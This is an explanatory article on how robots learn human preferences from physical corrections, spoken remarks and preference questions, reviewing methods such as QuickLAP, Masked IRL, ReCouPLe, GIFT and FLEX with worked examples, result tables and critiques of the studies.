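This takes almost no time to compute. It is also easier to understand after some rearranging. Without a remark, the same derivation gives δ = ΔΦ/Λ, which is the rule for corrections alone with a step size of 1/Λ. The combined change is a weighted average of that amount and the proposed shift:

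δ = w × μ + (1 − w) × ΔΦ/Λ, where w = 1 / (Λσ² + 1)

So the new weight always falls between the value the correction alone would give and the value the language model would give. The confidence largely determines how close it is to each.

Abi Nader and colleagues convert the confidence m into a variance with the formula σ² = k²(1 − m)² / (m + 0.001)², where k is a constant. If k is 1, a confidence of 0.76 gives a variance of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.24 gives a variance of about 10. The conversion makes sense only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, which they assume.

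### The cone example again

Suppose the driver steers away from the cone as before, and the language model proposes raising the cone weight by 2.

| Feature and remark | Feature difference | Proposed shift | Prior precision | Language variance | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone distance, specific remark | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.86 |
| Cone distance, vague remark | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.64 |
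| Lane alignment, not in the mask | −0.5 | 0 | 100 | 10 | −0.005 |

In the first row the change is (0.1 × 0.5 + 2) / (1 × 0.1 + 1), or 2.05/1.1. The language model's proposal has 91% of the weighting, so the result is close to 2. In the second row the change is 7/11. The proposal has only 9% of the weighting, so the result is close to the 0.5 that the correction alone would have produced. In the third row the lane weight hardly moves, although the correction alone would have reduced it by 0.5.

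The driving experiments used stricter settings than this example, with a prior precision of about 1 for features in the mask and about a million for the rest. The same correction would change the weight of an excluded feature by less than a millionth. This protects the lane weight, but if the first call wrongly leaves cone distance out of the mask, the driver can steer away from cones repeatedly without teaching the car to avoid them.

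The program also resets to the same prior precisions for each new correction, so a careless remark can move a weight as far on the tenth correction as on the first. The method does assume the driver's preferences stay the same within each drive.

### Results in simulation

The researchers tested QuickLAP on a simulated robot arm and on four simulated roads. The arm had to carry a block to a target area without getting too close to another block on the direct route. Avoiding the obstacle often meant moving away from the target, so a person's push could look as if they didn't care about reaching it. The remarks ranged from instructions like "Avoid the obstacle" to exclamations like "AHH!"

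On the roads, the simulated driver cared a lot about avoiding cones and other cars, and much less about puddles and lane position. It corrected the car up to four times per drive and made one of six remarks, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The researchers generated the corrections by running the car's own planner with the driver's true weights, so the corrections were ideal. Clumsy steering therefore can't explain the errors of the method that learned from corrections alone.

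The error measure compares the learned weights with the true ones after rescaling both, so it reflects the relative importance of the features, not the overall size of the weights. An error of zero means a perfect match. One comparison method used the attention mask but ignored the proposed shifts and confidence scores.

| Setting | Corrections alone | Corrections with mask | QuickLAP | Reduction from corrections alone |
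|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Cone, two lanes | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle, two lanes | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The error reduction of over 70% reported in the paper's abstract holds for QuickLAP on the two simplest roads, but not on the robot arm or the two roads with other cars. Averaged over the four roads, the reduction is 59%. Compared with the method that used the mask alone, QuickLAP reduced error by over 70% only on the cone-and-puddle road.

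Even that best result is uncertain. The paper reports an average error of 0.076 across the six remarks, with a standard error of 0.109. That can't be right, because the standard error of values that are never negative can't exceed their average. The figure may be a standard deviation, in which case the result still varied a lot between remarks.

The gains were probably smaller on the busier roads partly because all six remarks were about avoiding cones. On the two simpler roads, the driver's largest weight was on cones, at least twice any other. On the roads with cars, the driver put a weight of 50 on distance from other cars and 40 on cones, so remarks about cones gave the robot little help with the feature that mattered most.

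The mask alone made almost no difference to the arm and only a modest one on the busier roads, so most of the improvement there came from the proposed shifts. Some of that improvement may simply be due to larger steps, because the proposed shift can be up to five times the feature difference, while the mask-only method can change a weight by only about the feature difference. The researchers didn't test a mask-only method with a larger step size, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

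After one correction, QuickLAP's average error on the roads was already lower than the other two methods' errors after four. Specific remarks worked best. The average error was 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.277 with the vaguer "Be careful", which was still much better than the 0.514 from corrections alone.

A remark as vague as "Be careful" can help only if the language model has some information about the situation. The researchers tested this by giving the language model the driver's words without the feature changes or current weights. The error was substantially higher because the model couldn't identify which features a vague remark referred to.

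### Tests with people

In a pilot study, 12 expert users each made three rounds of corrections to a simulated robot arm with a 3D mouse, explaining their corrections aloud. Both QuickLAP and a version of it that used only the language model's output learned more accurate weights than a method that used only the corrections.

In the pilot, recording and processing a remark took about three to six seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers roughly 40 to 80 metres. Recording took about a second, transcription one to two seconds, and each of the two language model calls 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models and on-device transcription to bring the delay below a second.

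The main study had 15 non-expert participants, who drove a virtual car with a real steering wheel and pedals. Each participant used three methods: corrections alone, language alone and QuickLAP. With each method, they watched the driving behaviour they were to teach, corrected the car by steering and speaking, and then watched what it had learned.

| Measure | Corrections alone | Language alone | QuickLAP |
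|---|---|---|---|
| Error (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Understanding | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaboration | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Ease of use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictability | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than either corrections alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015). Participants also ranked it significantly higher than both (p = 0.022 and p = 0.048). On seven-point scales, they rated it significantly better than corrections alone at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.023) and at working with them (p = 0.029). The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant, and even QuickLAP scored below the middle of the scale on both.

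The three methods didn't differ in ease of use or predictability. The researchers suggest this is because participants both steered and spoke with every method, even when the program ignored one of the two. We therefore can't tell from this study whether people would find it easier to steer without having to explain themselves.

The improvement was also smaller than in simulation, with QuickLAP's error 21% lower than that of corrections alone, compared with an average of 54% lower on the same three roads with the simulated driver. Small differences are hard to measure in this study because each participant used each method on a different road. The researchers balanced the combinations across participants, but with 15 people, only about five used each method on any given road. Several of the p-values are close to the usual 0.05 threshold, so a larger study would be useful.

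### Why language alone fell behind

In simulation, language alone did as well as the full method, QuickLAP. Its error was 0.043 on the robot arm and 0.202 on the four-lane road, compared with 0.044 and 0.206 for QuickLAP. With the non-expert drivers, language alone did no better than corrections alone.

The name "language alone" is a little misleading, because the language model's prompts still include the feature changes even though the final formula leaves out the feature difference. In simulation, putting the correction into the formula as well added very little, because most of the remarks pointed fairly directly to one feature and the language model could use the correction in its prompts to interpret the vaguer ones.

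Real drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", but the car only had a feature for staying centred in a lane, not for which lane it was in. The language model therefore can't translate such a remark into a change in the weights with much confidence, and low confidence affects the two methods differently. The vague remark in the table above has a proposed shift of 2 and a variance of 10. The method without the feature difference changes the cone weight by only 2/11, or 0.18. QuickLAP changes it by 0.64, because it relies more on what the driver did with the wheel when the remark is unclear. This works only if the mask includes cone distance, which isn't guaranteed when the driver has mentioned only lanes.

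Abi Nader and colleagues also describe a less typical case, in which a driver told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. Suppose the steering reduced the total for cone distance by 0.5. Learning from the correction alone would lower the cone weight by 0.5, making the car give less priority to avoiding cones. With a proposed shift of 2 and a variance of 0.1, QuickLAP would instead raise the weight by 1.77. With a variance of 10, it would still lower the weight, by 0.27. In this example, the language model's confidence has to be above about one third for the weight to move in the right direction. The researchers report that QuickLAP prevented the wrong update in the real case, but they haven't systematically tested how it handles contradictory feedback.

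In the other case, a participant mispronounced "cone" as "coin". There was a cone on the road and no coin, so the language model inferred that the participant meant "cone".

The indirect remarks are a better explanation of why language alone did worse than QuickLAP, because the physical correction adds something there that the language model can't reliably supply. The other two cases show advantages over simpler methods, but they don't explain this result. When the driver steered the wrong way, ignoring the wheel would have been better. Context in the prompt resolved the "coin" mistake, and the language-only version had that context too.

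Neither kind of feedback can make up for a missing feature. If a driver really does prefer the right lane, adjusting the six existing weights won't fully express that preference, because the car has no feature for it. *QuickLAP* leaves adding features to future work, while *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken-style corrections to specify the features and demonstrations to learn how much each one matters.

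## How can language tell a robot which features matter?

Learning better weights can't make up for a missing feature, such as which lane the car is in. Suppose the coffee robot tracks only the height of the cup and how upright it stays, and that a direct path over the laptop has the same totals on both features as a detour around it. The two paths then have the same reward under any weights, so the noisily rational model always gives each a probability of 0.5. Even if the person chooses the detour a hundred times, the robot's estimate of the weights won't change.

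A feature can also be too narrow. A robot that puts a weight of 2 on distance from the laptop will still carry coffee straight over a phone.

The right feature may also be hard to tell apart from irrelevant ones. If there is an apple beside the laptop, a person's choice of the detour can't show which of the two they care about. If the robot learns the wrong one, nobody will notice until the apple moves.

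Doing without chosen features, as Christiano and colleagues did, takes a lot of data, and *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) points out that the data must also be highly varied for the reward to work in new surroundings. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot learn less from a correction that none of its features explains well. This reduces unintended learning, but it doesn't supply the missing feature. The robot also shouldn't add a feature every time something goes wrong, because sometimes an existing feature has failed to carry over to a new setting. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that adding another feature in such cases makes the list grow without limit and makes spurious correlations more likely.

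### Rewards that pick up the wrong feature

*Causal confusion* means that a model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour instead of one that makes it good. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons, and a program that knew the true reward labelled the comparisons. They used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

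| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples had the spoon in front of the person's face. The network learned to reward a low *signed* distance from the mouth, which is negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. With the spoon 0.3 units in front of the mouth, at the mouth, and 0.3 units behind it, a reward based on the actual distance gives −0.3, 0 and −0.3, while the signed version gives −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The two rewards agree everywhere in front of the face, but a policy that maximizes the signed version moves the spoon behind the person's head.

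Reinforcement learning successfully optimized the learned reward. The policy trained on that reward scored 277 under it, compared with 124 for the properly trained policy, but their true scores were −27 and 129. Accuracy on new comparisons didn't reveal the problem because those comparisons contained the same correlation as the training data. In the reaching task, performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles.

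More varied comparisons would help too, but someone has to think of including cases such as a spoon behind a head. A language model may be able to predict which inputs are likely to matter.

### Letting a language model choose features

Andi Peng and colleagues published three versions of this idea in 2024. The simplest is language-guided abstraction (LGA), from *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky et al., 2024). LGA uses GPT-4 to select the objects relevant to a task such as "bring me the fruit", then blanks out everything else in the image. The robot then learns a policy by copying demonstrations, without learning a reward. In a study with 18 people, using LGA took participants significantly less time than listing the relevant features by hand, and the resulting policies performed about as well.

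LGA can't help when the instruction leaves out what matters. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses the person's behavior. If someone takes a different route to throw away a can when a laptop is in the scene, the instruction "throw away the can" doesn't explain the change. The language model suggests hidden preferences that would explain it, such as "avoid electronics", and the system asks the person when no suggestion stands out.

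Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to reward learning. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. The robot plans the best trajectory under its current reward.
2. GPT-4o compares that trajectory with the person's demonstration and names one feature that would explain the difference.
3. GPT-4o writes code to measure the feature.
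4. Inverse reinforcement learning finds new weights. If the robot's new trajectory still differs too much from the demonstration, the cycle starts again.

In one test, a simulated arm had to learn to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. After the laptop moved, ALGAE scored a normalized reward of 0.93. Learning from the full state, which had 97 numbers at each step, scored 0.38, no better than choosing a trajectory at random. GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it wrote both the features and the weights from the task description alone. It tended to list many irrelevant features because it had no demonstration to narrow them down.

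ALGAE had no advantage over the version based on the task description when the hidden preference was to keep away from a person; both scored 0.53. The program also used the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have, to decide when ALGAE should stop. Peng and colleagues suggest that the person could make this judgement instead.

### Marking the parts of the state that matter

ALGAE learns a new reward for each preference. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one network for many preferences. The network takes the person's instruction as input along with the state, so it can handle a new preference when given a new instruction, without training another network.

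The state in their coffee task is a list of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. GPT-4o takes the instruction and produces a mask like QuickLAP's, but for these numbers instead of named features. For "stay away from the laptop", the correct mask has a 1 for each of the six numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and a 0 for the other 13.

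The program could set those 13 numbers to zero, but then an error in the mask would hide something important from the network for good. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty during training:

total loss = −Σ log P(demonstration | instruction) + λ × Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(state with number j changed) − r(state)|

The first part is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the noisily rational model, and it falls as the demonstrations become more probable. In the second part, mⱼ is the mask's value for number j. The program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each irrelevant number and penalizes any resulting change in the reward. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty.

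If the reward is linear and number j has weight wⱼ, the random change shifts the reward by half of wⱼ on average. The penalty is therefore proportional to the size of each irrelevant weight, so it pushes those weights towards zero but doesn't force them to reach it. If GPT-4o has wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still keep its weight away from zero.

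An instruction may also be too vague to produce a good mask. In that case, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person says "stay away" while guiding the arm in an arc around the laptop, GPT-5 can fill in "from the laptop".

Hwang and colleagues tested the method with simulated people who wanted the cup near various things, far from them, or at any distance, or who cared about its orientation. Five features with three options each give 3⁵ − 1, or 242, preferences, excluding the person who cares about nothing. An earlier method that used the instruction only as an input needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. When GPT-4o generated the masks, setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

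When instructions were clear, GPT-4o's masks kept every number that mattered, but about 21% of what they kept was irrelevant. With vague instructions, the irrelevant share was 47%, and clarifying them first reduced it to 30%. The clarified instructions included the right meaning 76% of the time. The test of the full system slightly favored it, because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers.

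They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, covering 50 preferences. They measured *regret*, the true reward lost by choosing a trajectory with the learned reward instead of the true one. With GPT-4o's masks, Masked IRL's regret was 45% lower than the earlier method's, and with perfect masks it was 59% lower. Two experts provided all the demonstrations, so the results don't show how well the method would work with ordinary users.

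### Giving a reason for a choice

Comparisons need this kind of help even more than demonstrations, because each answer provides at most one bit of information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask people to add a short reason to their answers. (The lead author is a different Hwang.) In their example, a person always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. The reward network can fit every answer using colour alone, and will then score a small red box above a large blue one. The reason "because the box is larger" would rule out colour as the explanation.

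ReCouPLe uses a network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in space. A pretrained language model turns the task description and the reason for a preference into arrows too. The reward depends on how far the trajectory's arrow points in the direction of the task's arrow. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's arrow into a part along the reason's arrow and a part at right angles to it, and trains the network to explain the preference with only the first part.

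Suppose one trajectory involves a large red box and another a small blue box, and the stated reason for preferring the first is size. Size contributes 2 to the first trajectory's reward and colour contributes 3, while size contributes 1 to the second and colour 0. The totals are 5 and 1, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, and further training changes little. ReCouPLe counts only the difference in size, which gives a probability of 0.73, so training continues to strengthen the network's response to size. One version also penalizes the squared difference in the rest of the reward, here 3² = 9, which discourages the network from using colour. A more lenient version only requires the stated reason to account for more of the difference than everything else does. Both versions limit how much of the total reward the stated reason can supply.

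The researchers tested this on simulated tasks with a large and a small cube. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and they swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often each learned reward gave the right trajectory the higher score after the swap.

| Test after swapping colours | Comparisons only | Reasons as an extra training signal | ReCouPLe (stricter version) |
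|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up cube, trained on two tasks | 60% | 62% | 82% |
| Place cube, trained on two tasks | 82% | 80% | 94% |
| Pick up cube, trained on four tasks | 71% | 70% | 77% |
| Pull cube, trained on four tasks | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Pick up cube from images, four tasks | 53% | 81% | 96% |
| Pull cube from images, four tasks | 59% | 83% | 98% |

ReCouPLe helped most when the network learned from images, where colour is easy to pick up. A simpler way of using the reasons also gave much of the benefit there. When the network received a description of the state instead, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than plain comparisons on the pulling task.

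People wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking up the cube was still 78%. But a program generated these reasons, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. Real people may give the first reason that comes to mind, or rationalize a choice they made on a hunch. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and they haven't yet tested the method on a physical robot.

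### From a laptop to electronics

A reason can identify the right feature but still be too narrow. For example, someone who protects a laptop from coffee probably wants to protect a phone too. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by asking GPT-4o for the intent behind a set of demonstrations. As in ALGAE, the language model compares the demonstrations with what the robot would otherwise have done, but the prompt asks for a general purpose, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".

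When new objects appear, GPT-4o identifies which ones play the same role as an object from training. The program then evaluates the new scene as if those objects were the old ones, using the original reward function without retraining. For example, if the robot learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, a phone takes the laptop's place in the calculation.

The intent determines which objects count as similar. Modelling clay belongs with a paintbrush in a bag for art class, but a toothbrush, which has a similar name, and a broomstick, which has a similar shape, do not. If the intent is instead to set aside *painting* supplies, the clay no longer belongs.

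In four simulated tasks with over 50 objects, Amin and colleagues measured how often the reward scored the better of two trajectories higher. GIFT did about 20% better than the next-best method on the two harder tasks, packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better on the two easier ones. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without first working out the intent.

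But GPT-4o sometimes chose an intent that was too broad or too specific, and GIFT cannot abstain when confidence is low. The substitution also gives the phone the same importance as the laptop it replaces, although a person may care much more about one than the other.

### Adding, generalizing and masking

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, by Audrey Lee, Nathan Dennler, Ilia Sucholutsky and Andreea Bobu, combines these kinds of repair. Its system, FLEX, uses a person's remarks to edit the list of features and then learns the weights from demonstrations. Suppose the coffee robot currently tracks its distance from a bowl, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o carries out three operations in order:

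1. **Add.** It checks whether the existing features cover the remark. They don't, so it proposes distance from the laptop and writes code to measure it.
2. **Generalize.** It works out the purpose of the remark, which is to protect electronics from liquid. It then looks for a property of the laptop that fits this purpose. The scene description lists the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic, so the feature becomes distance from electronic objects.
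3. **Mask.** It considers each feature separately and removes those the robot doesn't need, in this case distance from the bowl.

Dennler says this works because people have written so much online about ruining phones and computers with water and coffee (Chu, 2026, *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*).

The order matters because each operation works on the results of the one before. If generalizing came before adding, the new laptop feature would stay limited to laptops until the system went through the list again. Masking comes last so that GPT-4o evaluates each feature in its final form.

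The sample code in FLEX's prompts averages the generalized feature over all matching objects. As a side effect, passing over the laptop counts only half as much when there is also a phone at the far end of the table, unless new demonstrations raise the feature's weight.

Lee and colleagues first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid, where a robot had to avoid things like a hot stove and kettle but could ignore a fridge. They set up seven scenarios, one for each combination of operations the robot might need. The table gives the normalized reward.

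| Operations needed | Add only (ALGAE) | Mask only | One unstructured prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

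The mask-only method started with a long list of features written by GPT-4o and removed the irrelevant ones. The unstructured prompt asked GPT-4o for a complete new list in one step. This prompt worked almost perfectly in one scenario and badly in the simplest one, so much of FLEX's advantage seems to be reliability.

In 105 separate trials of each operation, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalizing 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one faulty edit, though a later operation might fix some of the faulty edits. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o and would probably make fewer mistakes.

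### Mistakes that stay hidden

The next experiment used a simulated arm and a series of five remarks. In the coffee version, the person first sees only a bowl and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. A laptop then appears, and the person says not to spill on it. Next the bowl overlaps with the laptop, so the robot's two features conflict, and the person tells the robot to ignore the bowl.

In the fourth stage, a phone lies on the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the person is satisfied. But a robot that tracks only the laptop would behave the same way. The difference shows only in the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone and that robot carries the coffee over the phone. Good behaviour in one scene therefore doesn't prove that the robot has the right features.

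FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two remarks and continued to do well in all five stages. The other methods got worse as remarks accumulated, because they collected irrelevant features and kept old ones that were too narrow. But the researchers designed the stages so that all three operations would become necessary, which favours a system that has them.

Twelve people recruited through a university, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then tried FLEX, ALGAE and the mask-only method. They watched simulated motion, because some of the methods made the arm move erratically, and typed their own corrections. They went through five stages with each method, comparing the robot's current path with a goal path the researchers had chosen.

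Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and leaving other parts of the task alone (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the mask-only method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). Its advantage over that method in leaving other parts of the task alone wasn't significant (p = 0.074). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences weren't significant.

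The researchers later combined the participants' remarks with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each series. But nobody corrected a physical robot and watched it respond. As in Bajcsy and colleagues' study, the participants were also conveying a preference they had been given rather than their own.

### When common sense is wrong about the person

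The main objection to all these methods is that a language model's predictions of what people usually want can override what a particular user wants. For example, someone may keep their phone in a waterproof case and like their coffee right beside it. If they say "don't spill coffee on my laptop", FLEX will probably keep the cup away from the phone as well.

Demonstrations can't always correct this. Once FLEX has combined the laptop and the phone into one feature, they share a weight. If a path is one unit farther from the laptop and one unit closer to the phone, the average distance from electronics is unchanged, so no weight on that feature can make the robot prefer this path, just as no weight on cup height could make it avoid the laptop. If the person made another remark about the phone, FLEX might add a separate feature for it, but the generalizing step could merge the two again.

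Masked IRL is less exposed to this problem. It uses the language model to decide which parts of the state matter, but learns from the demonstrations whether the person wants the cup near them or far away. Some of its simulated people wanted the cup close to the laptop, but they stated their preferences in their instructions, so the language model didn't have to infer an unusual wish that nobody had mentioned.

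Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations agree with the desired behaviour. Lee and colleagues say that FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for "personal or counterintuitive ones". Their experiments don't show how often this would happen, because every intended preference was conventional: keep coffee away from electronics, a candle away from tissues, and a bowling ball away from a wineglass. A more capable language model might generalize more accurately to unusual preferences, but it still couldn't know about the waterproof case unless someone mentioned it.

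FLEX also uses only part of what people tell it. A person who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" is asking the robot to give more weight to a feature it already has. QuickLAP would change the weight in response, but FLEX uses language only to edit the list of features, so the person would have to demonstrate how much farther away they want the cup.

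## What should a robot ask its user?

A person who wants the robot to carry a cup farther from a laptop can guide its arm to show how much farther, but this is tiring and people overlook things while they do it. The robot could instead show two paths and ask which is better, or show one and ask for a comment. Few people would sit through fifty such questions, so the robot needs a way to pick the useful ones in advance.

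### What a question is worth

The usual measure, information gain, builds on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If something has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses about a person and asks them to choose between paths A and B. Under the first hypothesis the person picks A with probability 0.9, and under the second they pick B with probability 0.9. The robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the person picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, which leaves an entropy of H(0.9), or 0.47 bits. Picking B does the same for the second hypothesis. Either way the robot's uncertainty falls by 0.53 bits, which is the question's information gain.

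The same number comes out if we look at the answers instead of the hypotheses:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | hypothesis)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew what the person wanted, because people don't always pick the better option.

| Question | P(A) under hypothesis 1 | P(A) under hypothesis 2 | First term | Second term | Gain in bits |
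|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Same answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Toss-up for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The coffee question (careful or indifferent) | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

In the third row, the robot can't predict the person's answer, but the answer would be pure noise, so uncertainty about the answer isn't enough to make a question useful. Subtracting the second term steers the robot away from such questions, which are also the ones people find hardest to answer. In the fourth row, the indifferent person answers at random, so asking about even an enormous detour would yield only 0.31 bits.

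The calculation also depends on what the robot already believes. If poor evidence has led it to give the first hypothesis a probability of 0.95, it will value the question in the first row at 0.12 bits instead of 0.53. It may then ask about something else and leave its mistake uncorrected.

### Finding what the demonstrations left out

Robots often get their initial beliefs from demonstrations, but people giving demonstrations rarely pay equal attention to every feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a way to find the neglected features. Someone deliberately keeping a cup upright will hold it at much the same angle in every demonstration. If they aren't thinking about a nearby laptop, the cup's distance from it will vary a lot.

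Some features normally vary more than others, so the program simulates demonstrators with many rewards and records how much each feature varies when they care about it and when they don't. Suppose the observed spread in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.05 for demonstrators who care about the laptop and 0.20 for those who ignore it. If caring and ignoring were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this person neglected the laptop is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 0.8. The full method compares every possible set of neglected features this way. Four features have 16 such sets and eight have 256, which is one reason to have a language model remove the irrelevant features first.

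A wide spread could still mean either that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they care but were focused on the cup. In this version of the noisily rational model, a feature's influence on behaviour is the person's weight on it multiplied by their attention to it. A weight of 0 with full attention and a weight of 2 with no attention both give 0, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two explanations.

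The robot in this first system asks for new demonstrations and names the feature it is unsure about. Twelve people tried this on a real arm, and normalized reward rose by 0.021 on average. Reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when the robot first played the behaviour it had learned. The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning program also treated demonstrations given after the robot named a feature mainly as evidence about that feature, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the explanation and this treatment.

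### Rebuilding the prior

Asking for another demonstration makes people repeat what they found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot ask preference queries about the neglected features.

The program first classifies each feature as well taught, underspecified or irrelevant. It separates the first two kinds by their spread, as before. To find the irrelevant ones, it asks GPT-5.2 ten times per feature whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task. If most answers are "no", the program marks the feature as irrelevant and uses the size of the majority as the model's confidence.

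Next, the program summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell curve over the weights, and edits the curve one group at a time. Suppose nine of the ten answers are that the apple is irrelevant. The numbers below are invented. Precision is again 1 divided by the variance.

| Feature | Group | Weight and precision from demonstrations | Weight and precision in the new prior |
|---|---|---|---|
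| Cup upright | Well taught | 0.6, precision 100 | 0.6, precision 100 |
| Distance from laptop | Underspecified | −0.2, precision 50 | 0, precision 0 |
| Distance from apple | Irrelevant | 0.3, precision 60 | 0, precision 90 |

The cup's weight stays the same. The laptop's precision of 0 makes every allowed weight equally plausible, which erases the misleading −0.2. The apple's weight moves to 0, with a precision of 90, which is the typical precision of the well-taught features (here 100) times the language model's confidence of 0.9. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the laptop, so a robot that chooses questions with the ordinary information gain formula will ask about the laptop.

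Merker and colleagues tested this with simulated people in the coffee scene and in a second scene, where the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. They left one or two features underspecified, which gave 20 combinations. Both methods chose questions by information gain, but the standard one started from the unedited beliefs. Reward with the new prior averaged 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had left both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them underspecified.

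A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full one. Much of the benefit therefore comes from discarding false conclusions about the underspecified features. When the program wrongly classed a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded good information, and the robot performed worse until the user's answers replaced that information.

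### Telling people where to look

The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. Suppose a detour is one unit farther from the laptop but scores 1.5 units lower on keeping the cup upright, and the person gives both features a weight of 2. The detour is worse by one unit of reward, so they would pick it with probability 0.27. If they consider only the laptop, the probability rises to 0.88. The program also leaves the other features out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so it correctly treats choosing the detour as evidence about the laptop.

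Merker and colleagues tested the new prior and the explanations, separately and together, in a study with 12 participants. Each person answered ten questions about simulated coffee paths for each of two tasks, under all four combinations. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001) and were about equally useful alone. Together, they helped more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002).

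Participants found the explained questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026), but they didn't significantly prefer the explained versions when ranking all four. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked doing the balancing themselves.

Every session used the true sorting of the features, and a program supplied the initial demonstrations. The study therefore shows how much a correct diagnosis helps people, but it doesn't test the language model's sorting or the detection of neglected features on human behavior. The researchers also told participants which four things to care about.

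### How explanations can hide trade-offs

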